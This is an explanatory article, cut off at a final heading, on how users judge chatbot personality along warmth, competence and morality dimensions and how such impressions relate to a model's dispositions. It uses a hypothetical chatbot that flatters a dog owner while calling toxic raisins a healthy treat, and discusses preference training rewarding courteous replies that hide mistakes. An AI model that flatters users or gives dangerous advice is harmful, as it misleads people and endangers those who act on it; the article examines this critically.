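# How users perceive chatbot personality, and how those perceptions relate to a model's underlying dispositions

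## What an impression of a chatbot is, and what a disposition is

Chatbot personality is the character that people perceive in the replies of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users call these systems kind, cold, clever or pompous, much as they might describe colleagues, and social psychologists study these judgements with tools they first developed to study judgements of people. AI safety researchers want to know how a system will act in untested situations, and whether the character that users perceive helps predict this.

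Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog has just eaten a handful of raisins and asks whether it matters. The chatbot replies that she is a caring owner and that raisins make a healthy treat. Raisins can cause kidney failure in dogs, but the user doesn't know this and comes away thinking the chatbot is friendly and well informed.

Her *impression* is the set of traits she now ascribes to the chatbot. The wording of the reply produced it, but it is a fact about her. The chatbot's *self-report* is the set of answers it gives to questionnaire items about its own personality, such as "I give careful advice", on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". It generates those answers as it generates any other text, and it might well rate itself careful a minute after the raisin reply. Its *behaviour* across situations includes whether it warns owners about grapes or chocolate, and whether it still warns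 them when they have already said that they see no danger. The raisin reply is only one observation of this behaviour, so it is weak evidence of the overall pattern.

A chatbot's *activations* are the numbers its neural network computes internally while it processes or writes text. The network processes text in fragments, and each of its many layers turns every fragment into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To look for a trait in that space, researchers can run the network on texts that display the trait and on texts that display its opposite, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space, and researchers use the position of new activations along it as a measure of the trait. They have looked for warmth and competence, among other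 traits, in this way.

Users' impressions of a chatbot, its descriptions of itself, its behavior and its activations may not agree. A chatbot can seem careful to its users and describe itself as careful while giving reckless advice about dogs, and the problem may or may not be detectable in its activations.

### Two axes in judgements of people

The usual vocabulary for impressions comes from research on how people judge each other. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave undergraduates lists of adjectives describing a person, with either "warm" or "cold" among them. That one word changed the students' overall impression of the person. An intelligent person seemed wise if described as warm but sly if described as cold, as Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) recount in their review *Universal dimensions of social cognition*.

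Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues took up the question in 1968 by asking which traits people expect to find together. Their students sorted 64 trait words into groups. Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, repeated the procedure at Princeton and set out its steps. Each student gets a pack of cards with one word on each, and makes piles so that every pile describes one real person the student knows. For each pair of words *i* and *j*, the researcher counts the students who put them in different piles; call this count *d*(*i*,*j*). Words with similar meanings should also stand in similar relations to every third word *k*, so the final measure of dissimilarity compares their counts across the whole list:

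*S*(*i*,*j*) = Σₖ [*d*(*i*,*k*) − *d*(*j*,*k*)]²

Multidimensional scaling then places the words as points on a map so that the ranking of the distances between them matches the ranking of their dissimilarities as closely as possible. The researcher adds dimensions one at a time, starting with one, and stops when another hardly improves the fit.

Rosenberg's group needed two axes. One ran from words such as warm, sociable, popular and sincere to their opposites, and the other from intelligent, skilful, determined and persistent to theirs. The axes were nearly at right angles, so knowing a word's position on one was little help in predicting its position on the other.

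This result depends to some extent on the words and on the people sorting them. Connor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures Support High-Dimensional Models of Impression Formation* that Rosenberg's group had picked 39 of the 64 words to allow a comparison with Asch's findings. When Friendly and Glucksberg added 20 items of campus slang to 40 ordinary trait words, two axes were enough to describe how 15 first-year students sorted them, but describing how 15 seniors did so took a third axis, for social standing at Princeton.

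### How six traits become two

Many later studies start from ratings instead of piles of cards. The table below shows invented average user ratings of six chatbots, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The trait words are real items from research on people. *Four Facets of Social Evaluation* (Koch, Smith and colleagues, 2024) validated a short questionnaire of this kind in five studies with 7,972 participants.

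| Chatbot | Friendly | Sincere | Honest | Capable | Skilled | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It runs from +1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (in perfect opposition). Every column here averages 4. Chatbot A is 2 points above average on "friendly" and 3 above on "sincere", and the product of the two is 6. The products for all six chatbots add up to 26. With ratings spread this widely, the sum could be at most 28, so the correlation is 26/28, or 0.93. The products for "friendly" and "capable" add up to 0, so their correlation is 0.

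Repeating the calculation for every pair gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.93 among the first three traits, 0.93 to 0.98 among the last three, and 0 between the two sets, which is a neater pattern than real data ever show.

Principal component analysis turns the pattern into axes. The first component is the weighted sum of traits that captures the most variation between the chatbots. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With all six traits scaled to the same spread, the first component in this table combines capable, skilled and determined and accounts for 49% of the variation. The second combines friendly, sincere and honest and accounts for 46%. Two numbers per chatbot can therefore replace six and keep about 95% of the variation. The calculation doesn't use the meanings of the trait words, so a researcher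 chooses the names "competence" and "warmth" after seeing which traits weigh heavily on each component.

Anyone who knows that raisins can poison dogs would put the chatbot from the opening example in row B. The dog's owner would put it nearer row A, perhaps partly because of the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression on one trait to raise ratings on others. Fiske and colleagues note that when people judge individuals, warmth and competence usually have a modest positive correlation. If a halo effect made "friendly" and "capable" correlate in the table, the first component would run from generally good to generally bad, and the second would contrast warmth with competence. The names researchers give to components are therefore worth checking against the traits each component combines.

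### Why these two: the stereotype content model

Rosenberg's map showed two axes but did not explain them. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, proposed that people judge others on these axes because they need to know what a stranger intends towards them and whether the stranger can carry it out. Warmth describes the stranger's intentions, and competence describes the ability to act on them. Warmth here includes trustworthiness as well as friendliness, so a charming swindler no longer seems warm once people discover the swindle.

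The theory is called the "stereotype content model" because it began with social groups. In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated how American society views 23 groups. Many groups scored high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. For example, respondents said society saw elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not very warm.

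In the model, each judgement also has a cause. People judge a group cold if they see it as competing for power or resources, and warm if they see it as cooperative or at least not in their way. They judge a group competent if it has high status, meaning good jobs, money and education. The evidence is stronger for status. Across the 23 groups, status and competence correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.97 among the other adults, and Fiske and colleagues later called the two "effectively, identical". Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53. These figures use ratings averaged over all raters, which removes individual quirks. Within single raters, the correlation between competition and warmth shrank to −0.22 and −0.11, and this is closer to the case of one user judging one chatbot. In experiments, people randomly assigned to compete came to dislike each other and people assigned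 to cooperate came to like each other, which gives the causal claim some further support.

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found that people judge AI systems on the same two axes. If the same account of warmth also applies to chatbots, a chatbot has an advantage from the first message, because it takes on whatever task the user sets and so looks cooperative.

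Warmth counts for more than competence in people's overall judgement. The 2007 review cites a study of 200 trait terms in which the two together predicted almost all of the variation in how favourably people judged a trait, with weights of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence.

Warmth and competence are best treated as the two broadest summaries of an impression, and they leave out a good deal. Connor and colleagues asked 2,188 people to describe 1,000 Facebook profile pictures in their own words and analysed more than 300,000 descriptions. They found both dimensions, but warmth split into sociability and morality, and competence split into ability and assertiveness. Other dimensions included age, gender, race, adventurousness and stylishness. The researchers avoided principal components analysis because it forces its axes to be uncorrelated, and they expected the dimensions of real impressions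 to overlap.

### A disposition is a conditional tendency

An impression belongs to the person who forms it, while a disposition is a property of the thing judged and concerns what that thing would do. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile now even though it may never fall. A full description of a disposition includes a trigger and a response. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break when struck.

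On the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would give a particular response were a particular trigger to occur. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states this definition and then rejects it, crediting the refutation to the philosopher C. B. Martin. The definition fails because the trigger can itself change the disposition. For example, a fragile glass that would harden the instant anything struck it would not break, even though it is fragile. The definition still works well enough for practical purposes, but for chatbots the response has to be a probability, because they usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. A chatbot's disposition to flatter, for instance, is how likely it is to flatter in each kind of situation, including situations that no user or tester has seen.

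Psychologists use the word "disposition" in a similar way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) adopts a psychological definition of dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts.

*EigenBench* (2025) describes a test that bears on whether a language model has tendencies of its own or just plays whatever part its instructions set. The researchers combined five models with five opening instructions, one neutral and the others calling for a persona such as "utilitarian", "empathetic" or "corporate", and scored how well each combination's answers fitted a set of values. The instruction explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21%. The exact split means little, because it would change with milder or more extreme instructions, but some differences between models did persist across personas. The instruction's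 larger share also fits the definition of a disposition, because an instruction is one of the conditions on which a response depends.

### Why a few pleasant conversations say little

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200. A user who has had 20 conversations with it has a 90% chance of never having seen any. If she initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to have this flaw or not, 20 conversations without dangerous advice should raise her confidence that it doesn't to only about 52%. Yet if the chatbot has a million conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice in 5,000 of them.

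Her conversations come from her own life, perhaps recipes and work emails, so they are not the random sample that the calculation requires. If the flaw appears only when someone describes a medical emergency, another thousand emails will not reveal it. She can also count only the failures she notices, and she counted the raisin conversation as a pleasant one.

Training also biases chatbots toward replies that make a good impression. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers in the tone they want. In preference training, human or automated raters compare replies to the same message, and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. Raters often see little more than the text a user sees, so they can prefer a courteous reply with a hidden mistake to a curt, correct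 one. Chatbots trained this way will tend to be agreeable in ordinary conversation, including those that would act badly in rare situations. Agreeableness therefore does little to help users identify the chatbots that would act badly.

We seem to allow for this with other people. According to Fiske and colleagues, people treat kind behaviour as weak evidence of a kind character, because even unkind people can be nice when it suits them, but they give a single mean act a lot of weight. They do the opposite when judging competence, where one impressive performance convinces them of someone's ability and a few blunders don't change their minds. A user who judges chatbots in the same way will be right to give little weight to friendliness, but will be too forgiving of mistakes. For example, the dog's owner may learn about raisins from a vet that evening and still ask the same chatbot about her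 own medication the next day.

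## The dimensions on which people judge AI systems

People could have judged AI systems on different dimensions from the two they use to judge each other. Someone judging a chess program might consider only how well it works, as they would with a toaster, or might wonder whether it can feel anything, which nobody asks about a colleague.

### Nine studies of AI systems

McKee and colleagues investigated the dimensions on which people judge AI systems in nine online studies with 3,300 participants. They submitted their paper in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the systems in it are older kinds: game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, voice assistants such as Siri, recommender systems such as Netflix's, and a few others, including self-driving cars and the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

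In the table below, ω² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a comparison accounts for, and *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rated how far AI systems and ordinary tools have intentions, goals and a mind | Higher for AI (ω² = 0.11 for intentions and goals, 0.15 for mind) |
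| 2 | 30 | Said whether they would feel grateful to each and thank it | More thanks for AI (ω² = 0.02), equal gratitude |
| 3 | 30 | Judged another person's thanks to each | More appropriate for AI (ω² = 0.09) |
| 4 | 99 | Described 14 AI systems in their own words | 9.4% of the content concerned warmth, 10.7% competence |
| 5 | 113 | Described AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition | 8.5% warmth, 11.5% competence |
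| 6 | 154 | Rated 15 AI systems | More competent than warm (*d* = 0.72) |
| 7 | 901 | Read about an AI system with helpful or other goals | Helpful goals seemed closer to people's interests (ω² = 0.01) |
| 8 | 903 | Read about an AI system that acts unprompted or waits | Unprompted systems seemed more independent (ω² = 0.06) |
| 9 | 1,040 | Played a game for money with an AI partner | Partners with aligned rewards seemed warmer (ω² = 0.09, later 0.31) |

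The first three studies suggest that people see AI systems as more than tools, but each had only 30 participants, so they provide little evidence about the size of the difference. In the next two, software matched participants' words against dictionaries for warmth, competence and other topics. Competence came up more often than warmth, by 14% in one study and 36% in the other. When people describe social groups, warmth usually comes up more often.

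In the sixth study, participants rated how "most Americans" view each system, a wording that reduces the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, voice assistants averaged 3.11 for warmth and 3.68 for competence. Game-playing programs scored about the same for competence (3.65) but lower for warmth (2.66), while recommender systems averaged 2.70 for warmth and 3.27 for competence.

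The same ratings fit the stereotype content model's account of warmth. Warmth rose by 0.42 points for each point of perceived overlap between a system's interests and people's. Competence rose by 0.25 points for each point of perceived independence but by only 0.11 for each point of status, even though status and competence are very strongly correlated in judgements of human groups. The researchers measured warmth by averaging only two items, "warm" and "well-intentioned", and shared interests with only one, "good for society". People who think a system is good for society will probably also call it well-intentioned, so a halo effect may explain part of the link between shared interests and warmth.

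Experiments are better evidence about causes. In the seventh study, participants read about an invented system called Rho. When the text described Rho as rewarded for helping people with their goals, participants rated its interests as closer to people's, but only by 0.16 points. McKee and colleagues estimate that this raised ratings of Rho's warmth by 0.09 points, which is hardly noticeable.

The effects were larger in the ninth study, where participants played for real money. A participant and an AI partner each received 10 tokens and chose how many to give away. Every token given became five for the other player, so a player *i* who gave *cᵢ* tokens to a partner *j* ended the round with

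*rᵢ* = 10 − *cᵢ* + 5*cⱼ*

If both players give everything, each ends with 50 tokens, and if neither gives anything, each keeps 10. Whatever the partner does, each token a player gives away leaves that player with one fewer, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. The researchers trained three neural networks to play the game. Each network's reward fell as the angle arctan(*rⱼ*/*rᵢ*) moved away from a target. The target was 0° for the network that favours itself, 45° for the one that aims for an even split, and 90° for the one that favours its partner.

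Participants read a description of their partner, played a round, and rated the partner before learning what it had given them. The average warmth rating was 2.26 for the selfish partner, 2.80 for the even-handed one and 3.08 for the generous one. After two rounds, when participants had seen the partner's choices, the effect on warmth was more than three times as large. Participants who saw their partner as warmer also gave it more tokens, while perceived competence made no detectable difference to their first choice. But they rated the partner after choosing, so some may have thought well of it because they had just been generous to it.

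In experiments by McKee and colleagues, people rated AI systems as more competent when the systems acted without waiting for a prompt. In the game, for example, the version of the partner that began choosing by itself scored 3.68 for competence, against 3.36 for the version that began only after the participant clicked a button. Their summary describes the systems seen as more competent as operating "independently from human oversight", but participants learned nothing about whether anyone was supervising either version, so the result doesn't show that people admire unsupervised AI.

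A September 2023 correction fixed a label in a figure caption and didn't change these results. The main limitation of the results is that the researchers chose the two axes in advance, so they couldn't show that two are enough.

### Chatbots that run on language models

Hernandez and Chekili (2024), in *The Silicon Service Spectrum*, derived the number of axes from the data. They used 22,056 votes on 17 chatbots, collected by the website Chatbot Arena in April and May 2023. Users of the site put a question to two unnamed chatbots and choose the better answer. Hernandez and Chekili defined the distance between two chatbots as the winner's share of the votes minus 0.5, then mapped the chatbots using multidimensional scaling, the method Rosenberg's group had used for trait words.

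A two-dimensional map fitted the distances better than a line, and a third dimension barely improved the fit. The researchers then checked which properties of the chatbots correlated with their positions on the map. The average correlation was 0.79 for six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.40 for ten measures of friendly wording, such as politeness and optimism, which software extracted from the replies. They concluded that users' preferences reflect both competence and warmth, and that competence matters more.

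The evidence for warmth is weaker than it looks, because a single scale of quality could produce the same map. In these data, GPT-4 beat Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with 76% of the votes, and Vicuna-13B beat LLaMA-13B with 81%. If only overall quality matters, the standard model for such contests multiplies these odds, and 76/24 × 81/19 is about 13.5. GPT-4 should therefore get 93% of the votes against LLaMA-13B, close to the 92% it actually got.

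On a straight line, though, the distances would have to add up, which would put GPT-4 0.26 + 0.31 = 0.57 from LLaMA-13B. That is impossible because the maximum distance is 0.5, when one chatbot wins every vote against the other. The actual distance was 0.42. Scaling can fit such compressed distances by bending the line, which requires a second dimension even if users care only about quality. The correlation of 0.40 is weak evidence for the warmth axis, because with 17 chatbots and two coordinates to fit, random numbers would produce a correlation of about 0.3 on average.

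In the first study in *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 207 Chinese participants each described language models in a few words. The researchers translated the words into English and sorted them with the kind of dictionary McKee's group had used. About 38% of the words concerned competence and 13% warmth, a much wider gap than for the older AI systems.

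Another 219 participants then rated how well 49 words apply to language models. Of these, 29 came from the free descriptions and 20 from a Chinese questionnaire on the "Big Five", the standard personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why ratings rise and fall together. After dropping 13 words that fitted poorly, they kept two factors, which together explained 53% of the variation.

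The first dimension is clearly competence. It includes words such as "intelligent", "practical" and "efficient", but also "patient" and "trustworthy", which count as warmth when people describe each other. Wu and colleagues suggest that users see a chatbot's patience as part of how well the software performs. That seems right to me, and I think it applies to trustworthiness too, since users may call a chatbot trustworthy simply because it gets its facts right.

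The second factor is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues call it warmth, and it includes "tolerant" and "enthusiastic", but eight of its 11 words are negative, such as "depressive", "cunning" and "unstable". The factor may partly reflect how willing participants were to apply any negative word to a chatbot. In the published table, "isolated" and "silent" also load in the opposite direction from "depressive", which makes little sense if the factor is warmth.

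In a further study, 178 participants rated the warmth and competence of a language model of their choice. Competence was a stronger predictor than warmth of whether they meant to keep using the model, with standardised weights of 0.45 and 0.19. Warmth better predicted how much they liked it (0.41, against 0.27 for competence), but the liking scale included the item "kind", which nearly repeats the warmth scale. Together, the two ratings explained 29% of the variation in intended use and 31% in liking.

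Finally, 207 participants rated language models and most people they had met on a scale from 1 to 7. Warmth was nearly equal, at 5.11 for the models and 5.06 for people. Competence was higher for the models, at 5.16 against 4.81 (*d* = 0.29). The warmth items were "warm" and "friendly", so the participants judged chatbots to be as friendly as people, but they did not rate honesty.

### Other ways to divide up an impression

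Other researchers have arrived at different dimensions, often because they asked about something else. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people about which beings have which mental capacities. Participants compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot called Kismet, and judged which of each pair was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans.

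Principal component analysis of 18 mental capacities gave two dimensions. *Experience* covers capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation. *Agency* covers capacities to think and act, such as memory, planning and self-control, and accounted for 8%. Respondents credited the robot with some agency but hardly any experience.

These dimensions describe what sort of mind something has, while warmth and competence describe its character. A user may find a chatbot very friendly and still be certain that it feels nothing. Studies that measure only warmth therefore leave out much of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a system.

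In robotics, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed scales in 2009 to measure anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. They assembled the scales largely from earlier questionnaires, so the five headings reflect what robotics researchers wanted to measure. Likeability and perceived intelligence are close to warmth and competence. The likeability items cover whether a robot seems friendly, kind, pleasant and nice, but not whether it seems honest.

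Colleen Carpinella and colleagues built the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, in 2017. They combined the Godspeed items with trait words from social psychology, had people rate how closely each word fits robots, and used factor analysis to find the groups. Three emerged, and the final scale has six words for each:

- warmth: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional
- competence: capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable
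- discomfort: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive

Warmth on this scale covers both kindness and the ability to feel, the latter of which Gray and colleagues would call experience. Discomfort is a separate factor, so a robot can seem capable and sociable and still unnerve people.

In a 2020 study of voice assistants, Sarah Theres Völkel and colleagues made the fewest assumptions. They borrowed a method from Big Five research, which is based on the idea that everyday language has words for the important differences between personalities. They collected descriptions from an online survey, people who talked to assistants in a laboratory, and 30,000 online reviews. From these they drew 349 adjectives, which 744 people then rated. The Big Five did not fit the ratings well, so the researchers proposed ten dimensions instead. Some, such as "approachable" and "serviceable", resemble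 warmth and competence, while others, such as "dysfunctional" and "artificial", have no obvious place in a description of a person.

### Friendliness and honesty

For anyone worried about AI safety, the most important objection to using two dimensions is that warmth combines *sociability* (being friendly and likeable) with *morality* (here, being honest, sincere and fair). A person can have one without the other, like a friendly con artist or a very honest person who is unpleasant to be around.

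Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group Virtue*, found that people's ratings of groups they belong to form separate factors for morality, sociability and competence. Participants also said that their group's morality mattered more to them than the other two. The pattern extends to judgments of individuals, so it may not just reflect special reasons people have to want their own group to be moral. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral Character Information Predominates in Person Perception and Evaluation*, examined which traits matter most in impressions of other people. In a later review, *Moral Character in Person Perception*, Goodwin (2015) concludes from correlational, experimental and archival studies that morality shapes impressions more than warmth does when researchers separate the two, though warmth still carries information of its own.

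*The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) provides some evidence of the same split for chatbots. The study examined how 373 people perceive text-based chatbots, focusing on the social cues common in customer service. A factor analysis separated competence, warmth and morality as three parts of a chatbot's perceived personality. For perceived mental capacities, the study found four factors where Gray and colleagues had two: the capacities to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose, and to think. Separate factors can still be strongly correlated, so people who find a chatbot warm may usually find it honest as well. But the result means that a questionnaire can distinguish warmth from morality when users perceive a difference.

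Words about morality made up about 11% of the free descriptions that Wu and colleagues collected, and words about sociability only 3%. This also suggests that when users bring up a chatbot's warmth unprompted, they think more about its principles than its friendliness.

A merged score can hide the difference between friendliness and honesty. Suppose a warmth scale averages four items: warm, friendly, kind and honest. Users give a charming chatbot that they have caught lying 7, 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5.5. They give a curt but truthful one 4, 4, 4 and 7, for an average of 4.75. The lying chatbot is rated warmer because three of the four items are about friendliness, and its high marks on those make up for its low mark on honesty. On the two items that Wu and colleagues used, "warm" and "friendly", it would average 7 and the truthful one 4, and its lies wouldn't affect the score.

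Separate scores solve this problem only if users notice the lies. The dog owner who believed that raisins are a healthy treat would probably have rated her chatbot highly for honesty as well as friendliness. Ratings of language models also grouped "trustworthy" with competence, so a morality scale for chatbots should probably use words such as "honest" and "sincere", which are harder to read as "accurate".

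### Why studies find different dimensions

Factor analysis can only find dimensions that the items cover. Without words such as "scary" and "dangerous", RoSAS would have had no discomfort factor, and a questionnaire with no items on honesty can't produce a morality factor. Conversely, ten words for "efficient" will form a large factor almost by themselves. Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Wu and colleagues found eight factors that passed a common statistical threshold in their first analysis, but kept only two because each of the others explained under 5% of the variation.

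The dimensions depend just as much on which systems are rated. The six invented chatbots in the previous section had a correlation of 0.93 between "friendly" and "honest", so both traits belonged to one component. Adding a charming liar, rated 7 for friendly and 1 for honest, and a blunt truth-teller, rated 1 and 7, leaves the averages at 4 but lowers the correlation to 8/46, or 0.17, with the same users and questionnaire. If all the chatbots in a study come from companies that train them to be both polite and truthful, the ratings may show a single warmth factor even though users can tell the two traits apart.

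How to interpret the ratings also depends on whether they vary between systems or between people. In the factor analysis by Wu and colleagues, everyone rated language models in general, so the factors describe how users' opinions differ. Ratings of "patient" and "intelligent" may go together only because enthusiasts give high marks for both. Hernandez and Chekili compared chatbots with each other, but had only votes for the better answer and no ratings of warmth. To find out whether users can tell an honest chatbot from a merely friendly one, researchers would need many people to rate the same set of chatbots on both traits, including some chatbots that are friendly but dishonest.

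## How wording and tone produce impressions and trust

The chatbot that recommended raisins also called its user a caring owner, though it could have made the same mistake without the compliment. To find out what effect the compliment had, a researcher would have to show some people the reply with it and others the reply without it. In experiments like this, a *cue* is a feature of the reply, such as a compliment, an emoji or the word "I". Cues shape the user's impression, which may then affect *reliance*, whether the user accepts the chatbot's answer and acts on it.

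### Varying warmth and competence separately

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 115 people talked to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. For 58 of them, hidden instructions told the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence, giving nine combinations. For the other 57, the chatbot varied in two kinds of empathy instead. Everyone discussed one topic (biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships) over 18 exchanges, two for each combination, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every second exchange.

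The table shows how far average ratings moved as one trait rose from its minimal level, averaged over all levels of the other trait.

| Rating | Warmth to medium | Warmth to maximal | Competence to medium | Competence to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | +1.31 | not significant | not significant |
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +0.53 | +2.56 | +3.02 |
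| Frustration | −0.67 | −0.74 | −1.95 | −2.16 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.51 | +0.41 |
| Perceived warmth | +1.75 | +2.83 | +1.12 | +0.86 |
| Perceived competence | +0.44 | +0.40 | +2.47 | +2.97 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed, which is unsurprising because people are used to machines that are good at things. But competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did.

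Nearly all of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Participants rated the maximally warm chatbot 1.08 points warmer than the medium one, but they didn't trust it detectably more. Going from medium to maximal competence added 0.34 points of trust, which is barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Few companies would release a chatbot as unhelpful as the minimal version, so differences between real products probably matter much less than the 2.31 points in the table suggest.

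The participants were also young, with an average age of 20.7, and many came from a university's pool of student volunteers. The study measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", and participants did not have to act on their answer. More seriously, Kadambi and colleagues do not report how accurate the replies were, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being capable from the effect of sounding capable. The model told to be minimally competent may have given bad answers, in which case participants were right to distrust it, or it may just have sounded unsure.

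In Kadambi and colleagues' study, warmth reduced frustration on average, and its effect on human-likeness did not depend significantly on the chatbot's competence (*p* = 0.154). These results give little support to the suggestion in their discussion that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human and more frustrating.

A chatbot can seem more human without gaining trust. In the empathy versions, trust rose by 0.50 points and perceived competence by 0.80 when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's point of view. Users may take being understood as a sign of ability. When the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings, human-likeness rose by 0.49 but trust did not change detectably. Among participants who saw the warmth and competence versions, those discussing health or relationships rated the chatbot 4.09 for human-likeness, against 3.32 for those discussing biology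 or history, yet the two groups trusted it about equally.

### The halo effect in chatbot ratings

The last two rows of the table show what looks like a halo effect. Raising competence alone made the chatbot seem 0.86 points warmer, and raising warmth alone made it seem 0.40 points more competent. Real users who have just had a useless answer will tend to rate the chatbot lower on everything, whereas "friendly" and "capable" were unrelated in the earlier invented ratings of six chatbots.

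Some of the trust that warmth produces may come by this route. Suppose that trust depends only on perceived competence, with weight *a*, and perceived warmth, with weight *b*. The changes from minimal to maximal then give two equations, the first for raising competence and the second for raising warmth:

2.97*a* + 0.86*b* = 2.31

0.40*a* + 2.83*b* = 0.60

The solution is roughly *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.11. Warmth added 0.60 points of trust, and on this rough estimate half of that (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30) would come from users giving the chatbot unearned credit for competence because it seemed friendly.

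The halo effect may partly reflect real differences in warmth between the replies, though. The instructions changed the whole reply, and a model playing an incompetent assistant may also write curt or careless sentences, which anyone would find less warm. A cleaner test would keep the friendly sentences word for word and change only the facts between them.

### Scoring tone automatically

Human ratings are too slow to cover the hundreds of thousands of replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduces scores that software can compute from the text alone. The first, HumT (short for "human-like tone"), rests on the idea that some sentences fit more naturally after "she said" and others after "it said", as if a machine had produced them.

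GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, supplies the probabilities. For a text *s*, cut to its first 300 characters, the score is

HumT(*s*) = log [ (*P*("He said" + *s*) + *P*("She said" + *s*)) / *P*("It said" + *s*) ]

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole string and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a billion, "She said Hello!" 5 in a billion and "It said Hello!" 3 in a billion. The score is log(9/3), or 1.10, so a human speaker is three times as likely as an "it". For a line of computer code the three figures might be 1, 1 and 4, which gives log(2/4), or −0.69. In the real data too, "Hello!" scores above zero and code below it.

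SocioT applies the same formula to other social qualities by changing the phrases in front of the text:

| Score | Phrases that raise it | Phrases that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "The friend said", or lover, mentor, idol | "The stranger said", or enemy, examiner, dictator |
| Social closeness | "My friend said", or partner, husband, wife and similar | "The stranger said" |
| Status | "He commanded", or proclaimed, demanded | "He pleaded", or mentioned, asked |
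| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" |

Cheng and colleagues do not score competence because they could not separate it from the topic of the conversation. They use status as a substitute, which suits human groups better than AI systems, for which McKee's group found only a weak link between status and competence.

To validate the scores, four students each judged 600 texts, half chatbot replies and half ordinary web pages. For each text they chose between two options, such as whether it more likely came from a human-like or a non-human entity. Their agreement was substantial for human-like tone and social closeness, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and at least moderate, above 0.4, for warmth and femininity. On every quality, texts that the majority placed on the positive side had significantly higher scores on average. But the students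 already knew the project, and they judged isolated texts. Their labels support the scores as measures of how a text reads, which may differ from how a user feels about a chatbot after an hour of conversation.

Across chatbot replies, HumT scores for human-like tone correlated strongly with social closeness (0.87), moderately with femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80). Replies with high scores use more pronouns, including "I", fewer long words and less analytical language. By this measure, a human-like tone is mostly the tone of someone familiar and not very powerful. However, all the scores come from running GPT-2 on the same texts, so part of each correlation may reflect biases in GPT-2.

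Cheng and colleagues also used HumT to study which replies people choose. In five collections of paired replies, with over 400,000 examples, the preferred replies were on average less human-like. The largest gap was only about 4%, and for greetings people preferred more human-like replies. These comparisons mix tone with content. In one pair, the rejected reply to a programming question began by promising to help, while the preferred reply began with the solution. The researchers then trained a model to write in a less human-like tone and had people compare its replies with the original model's. People preferred the new replies in 40% of comparisons and the old ones in 36%, which was not a significant difference. Tone by itself may matter little to which answer people pick, although they may still reward particular habits such as flattery.

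### A chatty assistant that gives false health advice

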